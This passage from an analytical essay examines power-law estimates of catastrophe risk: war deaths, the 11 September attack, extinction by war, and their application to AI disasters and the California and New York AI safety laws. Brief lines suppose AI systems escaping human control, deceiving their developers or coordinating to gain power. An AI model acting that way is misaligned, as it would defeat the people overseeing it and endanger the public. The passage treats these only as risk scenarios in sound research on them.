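| 3 | 1.4 times | 2.6 times | 14 times |
| 6 | 2.0 times | 6.9 times | 190 times |

The last column gives two standard errors for the ten invented accidents, and the middle column gives two standard errors for Clauset's line for interstate wars. That line starts at 7,061 battle deaths, about six factors of ten below eight billion, which is roughly everyone alive. Extended that far, the line implies that 1 in 1,600 wars above the threshold would kill that many people. If the slope is two standard errors flatter, the figure is 1 in 230, and if it is two standard errors steeper, the figure is 1 in 11,000, so the error is about sevenfold in each direction. At the size of the Second World War, the error is only threefold.

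More data would reduce the error very slowly. An analyst would need about 450 wars above the threshold, instead of 51, to bring the sevenfold error down to twofold. At the historical rate, that would take about 1,600 years of records.

These ranges assume that the line stays straight all the way. The doubt about its shape is usually larger, even over short distances.

### The attacks of 11 September 2001

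Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated the probability that an attack as deadly as the 2001 attack on New York would happen somewhere in the world between 1968 and 2007. Their database held 13,274 deadly attacks. The New York attack killed 2,749 people, and the next deadliest, a set of truck bombings at Sinjar in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500. The estimate therefore extrapolates to a death toll only about five and a half times the largest in the rest of the data.

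A rough calculation uses the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people. Above that threshold, a is about 1.4, so the share of these attacks that would kill 2,749 or more is (2,749/10)^(-1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. With 994 attacks, the chance of at least one that large is 32%.

The full method allows for error in the slope. Clauset and Woodard first removed the New York attack so that the estimate would not depend on it. They then fitted a curve to each of 10,000 bootstrap resamples of the remaining attacks and averaged the resulting chances of at least one attack with 2,749 deaths. They also tried two other curves, a log-normal and a stretched exponential, which falls faster than a power law but more slowly than an ordinary exponential.

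| Curve | Chance of such an attack, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold chosen afresh each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, threshold of 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential, threshold of 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal, threshold of 10 | 11% | 6–17% |

Likelihood-ratio tests did not favour any of the three curves. Clauset and Woodard concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier, which they defined as an event with a chance below about 1%.

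The chance is much less certain than that conclusion. A second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, gave 53%, with a range of 12% to 85%. Fitting attacks with each type of weapon separately and combining the results gave 56%. For attacks in OECD countries alone, the estimate was 3% when the threshold was set by the fitting method and 23% when the researchers fixed it at ten deaths, because the curve is flatter above ten deaths than below.

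### Objections to the 11 September estimate

The journal printed six comments with the paper, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Several argued that the threshold of ten deaths was too low, because the fit then depends mainly on attacks that killed a few dozen people.

Mohler (2013) examined bombings, the type of attack most likely to kill 2,749 people according to Clauset and Woodard. The fitted line departed from the data for the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings. Clauset and Woodard had chosen the threshold using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is insensitive in that range. When Mohler fitted a separate line to bombings with more than 80 deaths, the estimated chance of one as deadly as 11 September fell from 37% to about 4%. The evidence for the second line was suggestive (p = 0.07), and Mohler acknowledged that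 43 bombings might be too few to fit it.

Another *Discussion* (2014) fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, which can bend, at three thresholds. The chance of an attack on the scale of 11 September was 9% with a threshold of 10 deaths, 1% with a threshold of 50 and zero with a threshold of 100. The stated range for the last estimate was 0 to 0.2%, which is implausibly narrow for a curve fitted to the only 33 other attacks that had killed more than 100 people. The attack happened, which is strong evidence against a curve that gave it almost no chance. Leaving it out of the fit is the right way to test whether it was an outlier, but a forecaster should include it, as Clauset and Woodard did.

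The stated ranges may also be too narrow for the original estimates. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) generated artificial records for which they knew the true chance, and checked how often the method's 90% range contained it. The range did so roughly 90% of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. One of those two used data from a generalised Pareto distribution, for which the method tended to choose too low a threshold and too flat a slope.

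In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard accepted that more flexible curves might also fit. They preferred the power law partly because it was the only one for which anyone had published a mechanism. In one such mechanism, longer planning makes an attack exponentially deadlier but also exponentially less likely to escape detection, and the two effects combine into a power law. This is a reason to expect a straight line over the range where more planning leads to more deaths, but it does not establish where that range ends. Mohler points out that with a = 1.4, a record of this length has a 5% chance of containing an attack with more than about 12,000 deaths and a 1% chance of one with more than about 37,000. Those figures are hard to believe for attacks with knives or guns, which are in the same record.

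Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021, for three possible numbers of deadly attacks.

| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

The estimated chance here depends more on the number of attacks than on the shape of the curve. In the middle row, the choice of curve changes the estimate by a factor of 2.4, while going from the top row to the bottom changes the power law's estimate by a factor of eight. Mohler modelled the changing rate of attacks and found the middle scenario the most likely. No single attack in that decade killed as many people as the one on New York. In the middle scenario, the chance of this outcome was between 54% and 81%.

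### From past wars to human extinction

In *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller extended a power law much further and calculated that any given war has at least a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing eight billion battle deaths. Clauset's line gives almost the same figure, once we allow for the 44 of the 95 interstate wars below its threshold.

A forecaster turned this into a probability for the rest of the century in four steps:

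1. Double the figure to 6 in 10,000, because wars also kill civilians.
2. Assume one war every two years, the historical average. Over 77 years this gives a 2.3% chance of a war that kills everyone.
3. Assume instead that the world has become more peaceful since 1945, with wars five times rarer and half as likely to grow that large. This gives about 0.2%.
4. Put 35% confidence in the first assumption and 65% in the second. The weighted average is 0.95%, or roughly 1% by 2100.

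The doubling was a rough but reasonable allowance. The Second World War killed about four people for every battle death. At that ratio, a war with two billion battle deaths would kill eight billion people, and on a line with a = 0.53, wars of that size are about twice as common as wars with eight billion battle deaths.

The sevenfold error in the slope alone would widen the 1% estimate to a range of about 0.1% to 7%. The forecast also depends on the line staying straight for 2.7 orders of magnitude beyond the Second World War. On a line this flat, 30% of wars that killed 800 million people would go on to kill eight billion. The forecaster acknowledged that the line might not hold at that scale. Five other forecasters who discussed the estimate settled on 0.1%, mainly because it seems so difficult for a war to kill everyone.

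A critic of the forecast then tested how much the answer depended on the power law. The critic divided each year's combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 by world population and kept the worst tenth of the years. In those years, combatant deaths ranged from 0.015% to 0.15% of world population. The critic fitted all 111 types of distribution available in a standard software library and calculated the chance that a year's wars would kill everyone, assuming that half the dead would be combatants.

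| Method | Chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0122%, or 1 in 8,200 |
| Generalised Pareto | exactly 0 |
| Median of the 10 best-fitting distributions | exactly 0 |
| Median of the 100 best-fitting distributions | 6 in 10^14, or 1 in 16 trillion |
| Mean of the 100 best-fitting distributions | 0.13%, or 1 in 760 |

The power law gives almost exactly the same figure as the 1% forecast, which is equivalent to 0.0124% a year. The generalised Pareto gives zero because its fitted curve has a maximum death toll below extinction. The critic preferred the median of the 100 best fits, which is 6 in 10^14.

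The exercise shows well how far the answers diverge, but the fits provide little information. The worst tenth of 199 years is only about 20 years, and as many as 12 of them belong to the two world wars. The critic set the number of bins to the square root of the number of data points, which gives four or five bins for 20 years, and ranked the distributions by least squares. In Clauset and colleagues' tests on artificial data, fitting a histogram this way gave badly wrong slopes even with 10,000 values. With so few bins, almost any flexible curve will fit. More than 100 of the distributions each accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation, yet their estimates ranged from zero to more than 1% a year.

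The preferred figure is also very sensitive to the assumed share of combatants among the dead. Lowering that share from 50% to 10% raises the median about 14,000-fold, to 9 in 10^10. On a straight line with a = 0.53, the same change would slightly more than double the estimate.

The forecaster agreed that the 1% estimate was too high and should have allowed for other curves, but replied that the critic had overcorrected. A chance of 1 in 16 trillion a year is so small that almost no evidence could raise it to a level worth worrying about, which seemed wrong in a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads and active research on biological weapons. The forecaster also objected to treating each year as independent of the last, because a year in the middle of a world war is much more likely than other years to be followed by another terrible one.

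The critic replied that the figure was only a starting point, based on past deaths alone, and that people could raise it to account for modern weapons. This describes the method fairly, but small choices in the analysis change the figure by orders of magnitude, so it is too unreliable to serve even as a starting point.

### The mean or the median

Much of the dispute was about how to combine the models. For the 11 September attack, it hardly matters whether one uses the mean or the median. With the threshold fixed at ten deaths, the three curves give probabilities of 30%, 19% and 11%, so the mean is 20% and the median is 19%. But for extinction-level war, the mean of the 100 best fits is about 20 billion times the median.

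The critic argued for the median because a few extreme models dominate the mean. Thirty-three of the distributions gave an average chance of about 1 in 10^13 a year. Adding one more, which gave 0.02% a year, raised the mean by a factor of more than 50 million. The critic thought it absurd for one model in 34 to have so much influence, and noted that on a large forecasting website the median of people's predictions had been more accurate than the mean.

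The objection to this is that the curves are rival descriptions of the same wars, and at most one of them can be right. If we can say how likely each curve is to be right, the rules of probability tell us how to combine them:

overall chance = the sum, over all models, of (probability that the model is right) × (chance of the event if it is)

This is a weighted mean. If the 34th model really has a 1 in 34 chance of being right, it should dominate the total. The evidence from the forecasting website is less relevant because people answering the same question make errors that partly cancel out, and because few of its questions concern chances of one in a trillion.

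According to the formula, the overall chance can be as low as the median of 6 in 10^14 a year only if the probability that the power law holds all the way to extinction is below about 1 in two billion. Nobody knows enough about war to be that confident that it doesn't hold. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the general argument, using safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider as its test case. A calculated probability holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, so when the probability is far smaller than the chance of a flaw in the reasoning, we should not rely on it.

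The simple mean is also unsuitable, because it gives each of the 100 distributions the same weight and so depends on which ones the programmers happened to include in the library. It also implies about a 10% chance of extinction from war by 2100, ten times the forecast that the critic set out to correct. The critic is right that some of those distributions deserve very little weight.

Clauset and Woodard chose not to average their three curves, warning that averaging can hide the uncertainty about the tail and produce ranges that look more precise than they are. A weighted mean is more useful to a reader who has to make a decision, as long as the weights are stated and the separate results appear beside it.

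### Why the tail might bend down

We have to decide how much weight to give a straight line from what we know about how disasters grow, rather than from the record itself. The simplest reason to expect a downward bend is that the number of people is finite. A power law gives the same chance of going from 800 million deaths to eight billion as from eight billion to 80 billion, but 80 billion deaths is impossible because it exceeds the world's population. The curve may start to bend downward well before it reaches the limit, because the last survivors of a war would tend to be people far from the fighting, such as farmers in Australia.

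Wars may also become harder to sustain as they grow. The political scientists Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the very largest wars are rarer than a power law implies. They suggested that this is because public pressure to end a war increases as it draws in more of the population, and the diplomacy and logistics become too complicated to manage as it draws in more countries. Both explanations are plausible, but these pressures did not prevent the Second World War from becoming the deadliest on record.

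Large civil wars tend to calm down, as Clauset and colleagues found, and their sizes do not follow the line for interstate wars. But outside help may weaken this tendency. The Greek civil war of 1946 to 1949, in which both sides had foreign support, caused 154,000 battle deaths in a country of 7.4 million people. The researchers saw no tendency for large interstate wars to calm down, though they had few to examine.

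### Why it might bend up

New weapons could make the largest wars more common than the past suggests. No nineteenth-century army could have killed everyone on Earth, but nuclear and biological weapons might make that possible. Yet the same curve includes wars from both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. However, the critic estimates that the area nuclear powers could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since its peak in 1962.

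Disasters can also set off other disasters. A war that killed a large share of humanity could destroy harvests, hospitals and trade, and leave the survivors exposed to famine and disease. A curve of battle deaths leaves out most of this harm, and the records of smaller wars used to fit a curve may contain few examples of one disaster causing another.

The physicist Didier Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, calls events "dragon-kings" if they are too large to fit the power law that the others follow. "King" refers to the fortunes of kings, which can be far larger than a power law fitted to their subjects' wealth would suggest. Sornette contrasts dragon-kings with the "black swans" made famous by Taleb, which *Prediction* (2010) describes as extreme events from the same power law as the smaller ones, distinguished only by their size. Dragon-kings have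 a mechanism of their own, often a feedback that takes over near a tipping point, so they may give some warning. Sornette reports examples in six kinds of data, including city sizes, falls in financial markets, epileptic seizures and the energy of earthquakes.

If wars or epidemics had dragon-kings, even a straight line would underestimate the worst cases. But such events are hard to identify, because a power law also produces extreme outliers. In a record drawn from a power law, the chance that the largest event is at least r times as large as the second largest is r^(-a), regardless of how many events the record contains. With a = 0.53, the largest war would be at least ten times as deadly as the next in 30% of records, and at least a hundred times as deadly in 9%. For terrorism, with a = 1.4, the chance of a gap at least as large as that between 11 September and Sinjar is about 9%.

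Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings*, developed a test for whether an extreme event departs from a power law by more than chance would explain, and applied it to natural disasters, financial crashes and electricity prices. But better tests can't make up for a lack of recorded events. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, see clear evidence for dragon-kings in many systems but call the field very delicate, partly because data are scarce.

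### Why the record of wars cannot settle it

Clauset's line implies that a record with 51 wars above the threshold should contain, on average, 0.25 wars with more than 166 million battle deaths, ten times the toll of the Second World War. The chance that it contains none is 78%. That chance would be 100% if such wars were impossible, and still 29% if they were five times as common as the line implies. The absence of such a war is therefore only weak evidence against even a steep upward bend in the curve beyond that size, and it hardly helps distinguish a line that continues straight from one that stops.

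An early end to a curve is equally hard to interpret, as with the truncated earthquake curves for Iran and Turkey. A longer record would help only if the conditions that produced it stayed the same. White (2013), in another of the comments on the terrorism paper, gives an example. Three American presidents were assassinated between 1865 and 1901, and none before. A forecaster in 1864 who relied on past frequencies would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years. A forecaster in 1902 using the same method would have expected about five during the twentieth century, but there was only one more.

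### What to report

A careful analyst first checks how far the event's size is from both the largest event in the data and the fitting threshold. These distances can differ greatly between two estimates made with the same formula.

| | Attack as deadly as 11 September | War that kills eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Largest event used in the fit | about 500 deaths | 16.6 million battle deaths |
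| Distance beyond it | 0.7 factors of ten | 2.7 factors of ten |
| Range over models | 11–35% in 40 years, or close to zero with a high threshold | zero to about 1% by 2100, and higher under some curves |
| Assumption that matters most | whether attacks with ten deaths are a guide to the deadliest | whether the line stays straight beyond the Second World War |

The analyst should report the range of estimates across models alongside the uncertainty range for each model. A power law's error bars show how uncertain its slope is, and they may exclude the estimate from another curve that fits the data just as well. The analyst should also report results for several thresholds, since raising the threshold alone reduced the estimate for 11 September from 9% to zero.

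The estimate also needs a stated period, because the period changes how large a risk sounds. White points out that an 11–35% chance over 40 years seems ominous, while the same risk expressed per day, around 1 in 100,000, seems negligible. A planner needs to convert either figure to the period the decision covers before using it.

Finally, the analyst should show how the estimate changes with the most important assumption, which is that the line stays straight. For extinction by war, the estimated chance by 2100 is about 1% for a reader who is certain of this assumption, about 0.1% for one who gives it a 10% chance, and about 0.01% for one who gives it a 1% chance. The last two figures exclude any risk that remains if the line bends.

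## Applying the reasoning to AI catastrophe

Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to draw an F-N curve. People who apply this reasoning to AI have to borrow a slope from other disasters or derive one from a theory. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI could cause harm on any scale, from a single death to human extinction. The small end of this range has evidence behind it. In 2023, Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, found at most a few dozen AI incidents in which people had died, and more reasonably fewer than ten. The large end depends on arguments about what future systems could do.
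2. The F-N curve for these harms is flatter than -1. The only support for this is an analogy with wars, epidemics and other disasters.
3. Most expected deaths therefore come from the worst cases. This is arithmetic, and it holds if the line stays straight up to the cap.
4. The small number of incidents so far therefore tells us little about the total risk.

The fourth step is too strong. On a straight line that starts at one death and has a = 0.5, one fatal incident in ten kills at least 100 people. If a complete record contained 30 fatal incidents and none had killed 100, we could reject that line at the 5% level. Rejecting a line with a = 0.9 would take about 190 such incidents. A long run of small incidents is therefore evidence against a flat, straight line, but not against a catastrophe with a separate cause, which need not lie on that line.

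### Borrowing a slope from past catastrophes

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt pooled wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters from Wikipedia's lists and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% in less than a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics.

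Since 1500, fast catastrophes that killed at least 1% of humanity have happened about 0.02 times a year, or twice a century. Steinhardt puts the rate for those that kill at least 10% at 0.002 a year, which gives an exponent of a = 1 between the two sizes. The rate for 0.1% is 0.08 a year, so the exponent between 0.1% and 1% is 0.6. The curve bends downward, and Steinhardt suggests that, as with epidemics, the true distribution may be log-normal or the lists may omit many smaller events.

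An exponent of 1 estimated from 17 events has a standard error of about 0.24, so the plausible range is 0.5 to 1.5. We therefore can't tell from the pooled record whether the largest disasters account for most expected deaths. If we extend the line from the rate of disasters that kill at least 1% of humanity to the rate of those that kill everyone, an exponent of 0.5 implies an extinction every 500 years, and an exponent of 1.5 implies one every 50,000 years.

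Steinhardt does not extend the line that far, with good reason. With a = 1, it implies one extinction every 5,000 years, which would give humanity about a 2 in a billion chance of surviving for 100,000 years. *Homo sapiens* has lasted longer than that. The philosopher Toby Ord used the age of our species to estimate the chance of extinction from natural causes at about 1 in 400,000 a year, a figure that Freitas-Groff quotes. The comparison isn't perfect, because prehistoric people were too scattered for a single war or epidemic to reach them all, and only the descendants of survivors can make such an estimate. But the line gives a rate 80 times higher than Ord's, so the true curve probably bends below it somewhere between 10% and 100%, at least for the kinds of catastrophe on Steinhardt's list.

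The historical rate implies a 5% chance over 25 years of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Steinhardt adds 10 percentage points for AI, a personal estimate that is not derived from the curve, and leaves the case for it to a separate post. No past technology has directly caused a catastrophe on this scale, but AI shares features with things that have. It can copy itself and adapt, as a pathogen does, and large numbers of AI systems might coordinate to gain power, as armies do. These similarities are a reason to treat AI as more dangerous than most inventions, but they don't determine whether the right addition is 1, 10 or 30 percentage points.

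Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes, which are sets of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. Each gives an estimate of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within 50 years.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Weighted average | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other threats that people have linked to extinction | 0 | 0.005% | 0.06% |
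| Arrival of a more capable species | 0 | 6.7% | 67% |
| Earlier inventions that looked dangerous | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| AI incidents so far | 0 | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Consumer products with a serious defect | almost 0 | 2.3% | 59% |

(For AI incidents, Freitas-Groff lists 0.1% as the highest estimate, but that is the figure for ten years.)

Depending on how the classes were combined, the estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Much of that range comes from deciding what belongs in a class. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived, so a class containing only humans gives an average of about 50%. If no other primates caused such extinctions, the average falls to 6% for a class of all eight species of great ape and to 0.1% for all 450 species of primate.

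Counting inventions raises the same problem. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on how many inventions the analyst counts as having looked dangerous. Freitas-Groff's rule gives a 1/(2n + 2) chance of extinction after n inventions that did not cause it. That is about 6% if there were seven such inventions and 0.6% if there were 80.

Most of these estimates are single frequencies that don't come from an F-N curve. The two exceptions are the AI incidents and the highest estimate in the first row, which extends a power law for biological attacks to eight billion deaths and gives a chance of 1 in 89,000 a year.

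### Asking forecasters for the curve

A forum post, *The curve of AI death*, assumes that deaths from AI follow some sort of power law, because deaths from plagues and wars seem to. It rejects a scenario in which a few people die in self-driving cars and then, within a few years, everyone dies at once. It argues that the case for this scenario is too vague to justify such a large departure from the usual pattern.

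The post's author then set up questions on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Bets on extinction are nearly useless as forecasts, because nobody who bets on it can collect the winnings. This problem is much smaller for bets on lower death tolls, and prices at several death tolls would trace a curve.

The post gives no prices, but converting them to an F-N exponent would be simple. Suppose traders put the chance of an AI disaster with at least 100 deaths by some date at 20%, and the chance of one with at least 10,000 deaths at 5%. These chances correspond to 0.22 and 0.05 expected events, so a hundredfold increase in deaths divides the frequency by 4.3, and the exponent a is 0.32. If the second price were 1% instead, a would be 0.67, so a difference of four percentage points, in a range where few traders have any experience, would roughly double the exponent.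 If traders follow the post's advice and start from the slopes of other disasters, the slope implied by their prices will largely reflect those slopes.

Fitting a curve to AI catastrophes also requires deciding which disasters count. A reader asked whether to include a pandemic that killed more than ten million people after a laboratory used AI to design the pathogen. The author had no firm answer, but would be less inclined to count it if people had made an obvious blunder or the laboratory had a poor safety record. The author would be more inclined to count it if AI was the reason the pathogen was so infectious or deadly. One such decision could add or remove the largest event on the curve.

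### Deriving a heavy tail from a threshold

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive the tail from a mechanism, without using data. The model has a control parameter that fluctuates at random, such as the computing power used in training or the strength of attacks on a system's safeguards. The system stays in a safe state and causes no loss while the parameter is below a critical value. When the parameter crosses that value, the system moves to a different state, and the loss depends on how far the parameter exceeds it.

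If the parameter exceeds the critical value by d, the new state has a size proportional to d^m. The loss is proportional to that size raised to the power p, and therefore to d^(mp). Perrier's main example is the fold, the simplest sudden transition in the mathematical field of catastrophe theory, for which m = 1/2. Perrier suggests matching the tail index, xi, to 1/(mp). For a fold where the loss is proportional to the size of the state, p = 1 and xi = 2, so a = 0.5, which gives a very flat curve.

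The algebra does not support that match. A loss larger than y requires d to exceed a constant times y^(1/(mp)), so the tail of the losses depends on how often the parameter overshoots by that much. If the chance of an overshoot larger than d falls as d^(-b), the F-N exponent a is b/(mp). For a fold with p = 1, this gives a = 2b, so the curve for losses is steeper than the curve for overshoots. With b = 1, a is 2, not 0.5. If large overshoots are exponentially rare, the losses in this example have no heavy tail. The flat curve has to come from the assumed distribution of the parameter, which nobody has measured.

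Perrier's central theorem also does not fit the fold, because it assumes that the overshoot needed for a loss of y shrinks towards zero as y increases, whereas in the fold it grows. The assumption holds in another version that Perrier mentions, where the loss becomes enormous just above the critical value. That version produces a power law under almost any smooth distribution of the parameter, with a = 1/(mp). With m = 1/2, the curve's slope is flatter than -1 only if p is greater than 2. But in this version a system does the most damage when it barely crosses the critical value and less when it goes far beyond it, which is hard to reconcile with the usual worry about ever more powerful AI.

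AI systems may have thresholds, and crossing one could be disastrous. To infer anything about the slope from the model, researchers would have to identify a real parameter, find its critical value and measure how often the parameter comes close to that value.

### What AI incident databases could support

Freitas-Groff also tried to fit curves directly to deaths in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Normal and log-normal curves put the chance of eight billion deaths in a year at zero. A power law gave 1 in 43,000 for deaths that AI caused directly, 1 in 22,000 when indirect deaths were included, and 1 in 9,600 for people killed or repressed. None of the fits passed a statistical test, and Freitas-Groff advised being very sceptical of them all.

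The estimate for a single serious incident shows how weak the data are. For direct deaths, the power law gives a 1 in 205 million chance that an incident kills eight billion people, which implies a slope of a = 0.84 if the line starts at one death. With ten fatal incidents, the standard error of that slope would be 0.27. Slopes within two standard errors would put the chance anywhere from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 37 trillion.

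Including indirect deaths lowers a to 0.65, and including repression lowers it to 0.49. All three values are below 1, but they are not evidence for the second step of the argument. The 0.49 estimate counts repressed people as well as deaths, and with ten incidents the plausible ranges for the other two values extend above 1.

A larger database would reduce the standard error but wouldn't fix problems with how people collect the entries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes these problems, following a workshop with 22 experts. Developers publicise successes more readily than failures. Many reports establish that an incident happened but not which tools or capabilities the AI system used, and sources differ widely in their estimates of the damage. It is also hard to separate the AI's contribution from that of the people involved. Databases of software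 vulnerabilities, for instance, typically don't record that AI played a part, even when other sources confirm it.

Doubtful attribution matters most at the right-hand end of an F-N curve, where there are few or no events. Software also makes it harder to decide what counts as one event. If the same fault kills one person in each of 20 car crashes, someone compiling the record could list 20 events with one death each or one event with 20 deaths.

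The analyst also needs a measure of exposure, and yearly frequencies are misleading while AI use is growing quickly. Freitas-Groff found that 0.03% of all AI companies since 1982 had had a critical incident, compared with 11% of major AI companies. The second rate is more than 300 times the first, and it isn't clear which one applies to a future system.

AI systems also change much faster than railways do. If an AI database gained five usable fatal incidents a year, it would take ten years to reach the 50 or so needed for a reliable slope, and the earliest entries would describe systems that nobody used any more. Jackson and colleagues add that as AI becomes part of ordinary work, including the work of attackers, it will be harder to find recent attacks made without AI to compare with those that used it.

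New laws will improve incident reporting, but the reports probably won't yield an F-N curve. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, including any loss of control that causes death or injury. The state will publish yearly summaries from January 2027. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules, with a 72-hour deadline and summaries from January 2028, according to the amending bill published by the New York State Senate.

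Both states will publish only anonymised and aggregated information, but an F-N curve needs a separate death toll for each incident. Both laws also exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, so any curve based on that definition would omit most military uses.

### Whether one curve can cover AI harms

Critics object that an event that has never happened has no frequency. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem and turned to risk models, and researchers are now trying such models for AI. Jackson and colleagues describe one approach, in which analysts choose a scenario such as a cyberattack, estimate how often attackers try it and how likely each step is to succeed, and multiply these estimates by the damage. They then ask experts how much AI would change each number.

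The results of AI risk models are hard to check because the catastrophes they describe have not happened and few people have documented the near misses, whereas flood models can be compared with flood records. A model also covers only the scenarios its builders thought of, so Jackson and colleagues suggest treating many current results as lower bounds.

They also warn that most models treat the steps as independent, although a system good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds one time in 16. Now suppose the AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at every step, or weak, with a 10% chance at every step. The average chance per step is still 50%, but the attack succeeds about one time in three.

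A yearly frequency may also be the wrong quantity. If the danger is greatest in the first few years after superhuman AI appears, a constant rate will be too low at first and too high later. For this reason, Freitas-Groff gives separate estimates for the technology's first ten years, first fifty years and whole lifetime. Such a risk is more like the risk of a single dangerous operation than the risk of repeated train accidents.

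A more serious difficulty is that small and large AI disasters may have different causes. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian has little in common with a terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon, or a system that escapes human control. Freitas-Groff points out that killing every human by accident would be very difficult, but that a system pursuing a goal could keep trying. If the largest disasters have their own cause, extending a line fitted to small incidents could give an estimate of the chance of extinction that is far too low or far too high.

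Extreme events can dominate expected deaths even without a power law. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that AI kills eight billion people contributes 800,000 expected deaths a year, whatever the slope of the F-N curve for smaller incidents. The disagreement is then entirely about the 1 in 10,000 probability, and the flat F-N curves for wars and epidemics give someone who doubts that probability no reason to accept it.

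Warnings could make the curve steeper. If an AI system contributes to 100 deaths, governments and companies may restrict similar systems before one kills a million people, which is part of the purpose of the new reporting rules. This argument is strongest when large disasters have the same causes as earlier, smaller ones and people have years to respond. It is weaker if AI improves faster than regulators can act, or if a system deceives its developer. SB 53 lists certain deception of that kind as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so some warnings may involve no deaths and would never appear on an F-N curve.

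The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence in either direction. Ten years without one would be compatible, at the 95% level, with any constant yearly chance from zero to about 26%. The lack of data does not show that the tail is thin, nor does it support any particular heavy tail, so anyone who assumes a = 0.5 would need to justify that choice separately.

### Legal thresholds and expected deaths

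Lawmakers have had to decide how large an AI disaster must be to count as catastrophic. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

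New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both states changed the number during drafting. An analysis from the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 53 that set it at more than 100 people. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used 100 or more, according to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). In March 2026, New York's governor signed the amendments that introduced the current definition, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

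If we treat the cut-off as a death toll, halving it multiplies the frequency of qualifying incidents by 2^a. The frequency rises by only 41% if a = 0.5 but quadruples if a = 2. On a flat curve, the choice of cut-off matters little because most of the expected deaths come from incidents with tolls far above either value.

The laws set a severity but no frequency. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a limit on risk needs both, and that it can consist of one such pair or several. A single pair is not enough when the slope is unknown. Suppose a regulator decided that incidents with more than 50 deaths must happen no more than once in 100 years, and that AI exactly met this limit. The table shows what would follow for different slopes, assuming a straight F-N line and excluding events beyond the cap.

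| a | Yearly chance of at least 1 million deaths | Expected deaths a year, cap of 1 million | Expected deaths a year, cap of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 14,000 | 71 | 6,400 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 100,000 | 22 | 340 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 million | 5.0 | 9.6 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 270 million | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 38 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All five lines meet the limit exactly. With the higher cap, expected deaths differ by a factor of more than 6,000 between the first row and the last.

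Adding limits at larger death tolls solves much of this problem, even when the slope is unknown. An F-N curve never rises, so a limit at one death toll also restricts the frequency of every larger disaster. With only the 1 in 100 limit, expected deaths could reach 80 million a year, if every qualifying incident killed everyone. A second limit of 1 in a million a year for a million deaths reduces that maximum to about 18,000. If the regulator also sets limits of 1 in 10,000 for 10,000 deaths and 1 in 100 million for 100 million deaths, the maximum falls to about 380.

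Regulators in other industries already set limits at several points on the F-N curve, though they disagree about where to put them. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Dutch nuclear rules use a limit with a slope of -2, which allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for accidents with ten deaths and 1 in 10 million for those with 100. Extended to a million deaths, this limit would allow a yearly chance of 1 in 10^15.

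A regulator could write such a number into law, but no developer could show that its system met it, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be far higher than the limit. Jackson and colleagues note that enforcing a limit may call for conservative estimates or upper bounds, whereas current models of AI risk tend to give lower bounds. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers would also have a reason to produce low estimates. Uncertainty about the slope gives them a lot of room to do so. A company that chose a = 1 instead of a = 0.5 in the example above would cut its estimated chance of a million deaths by a factor of 140.

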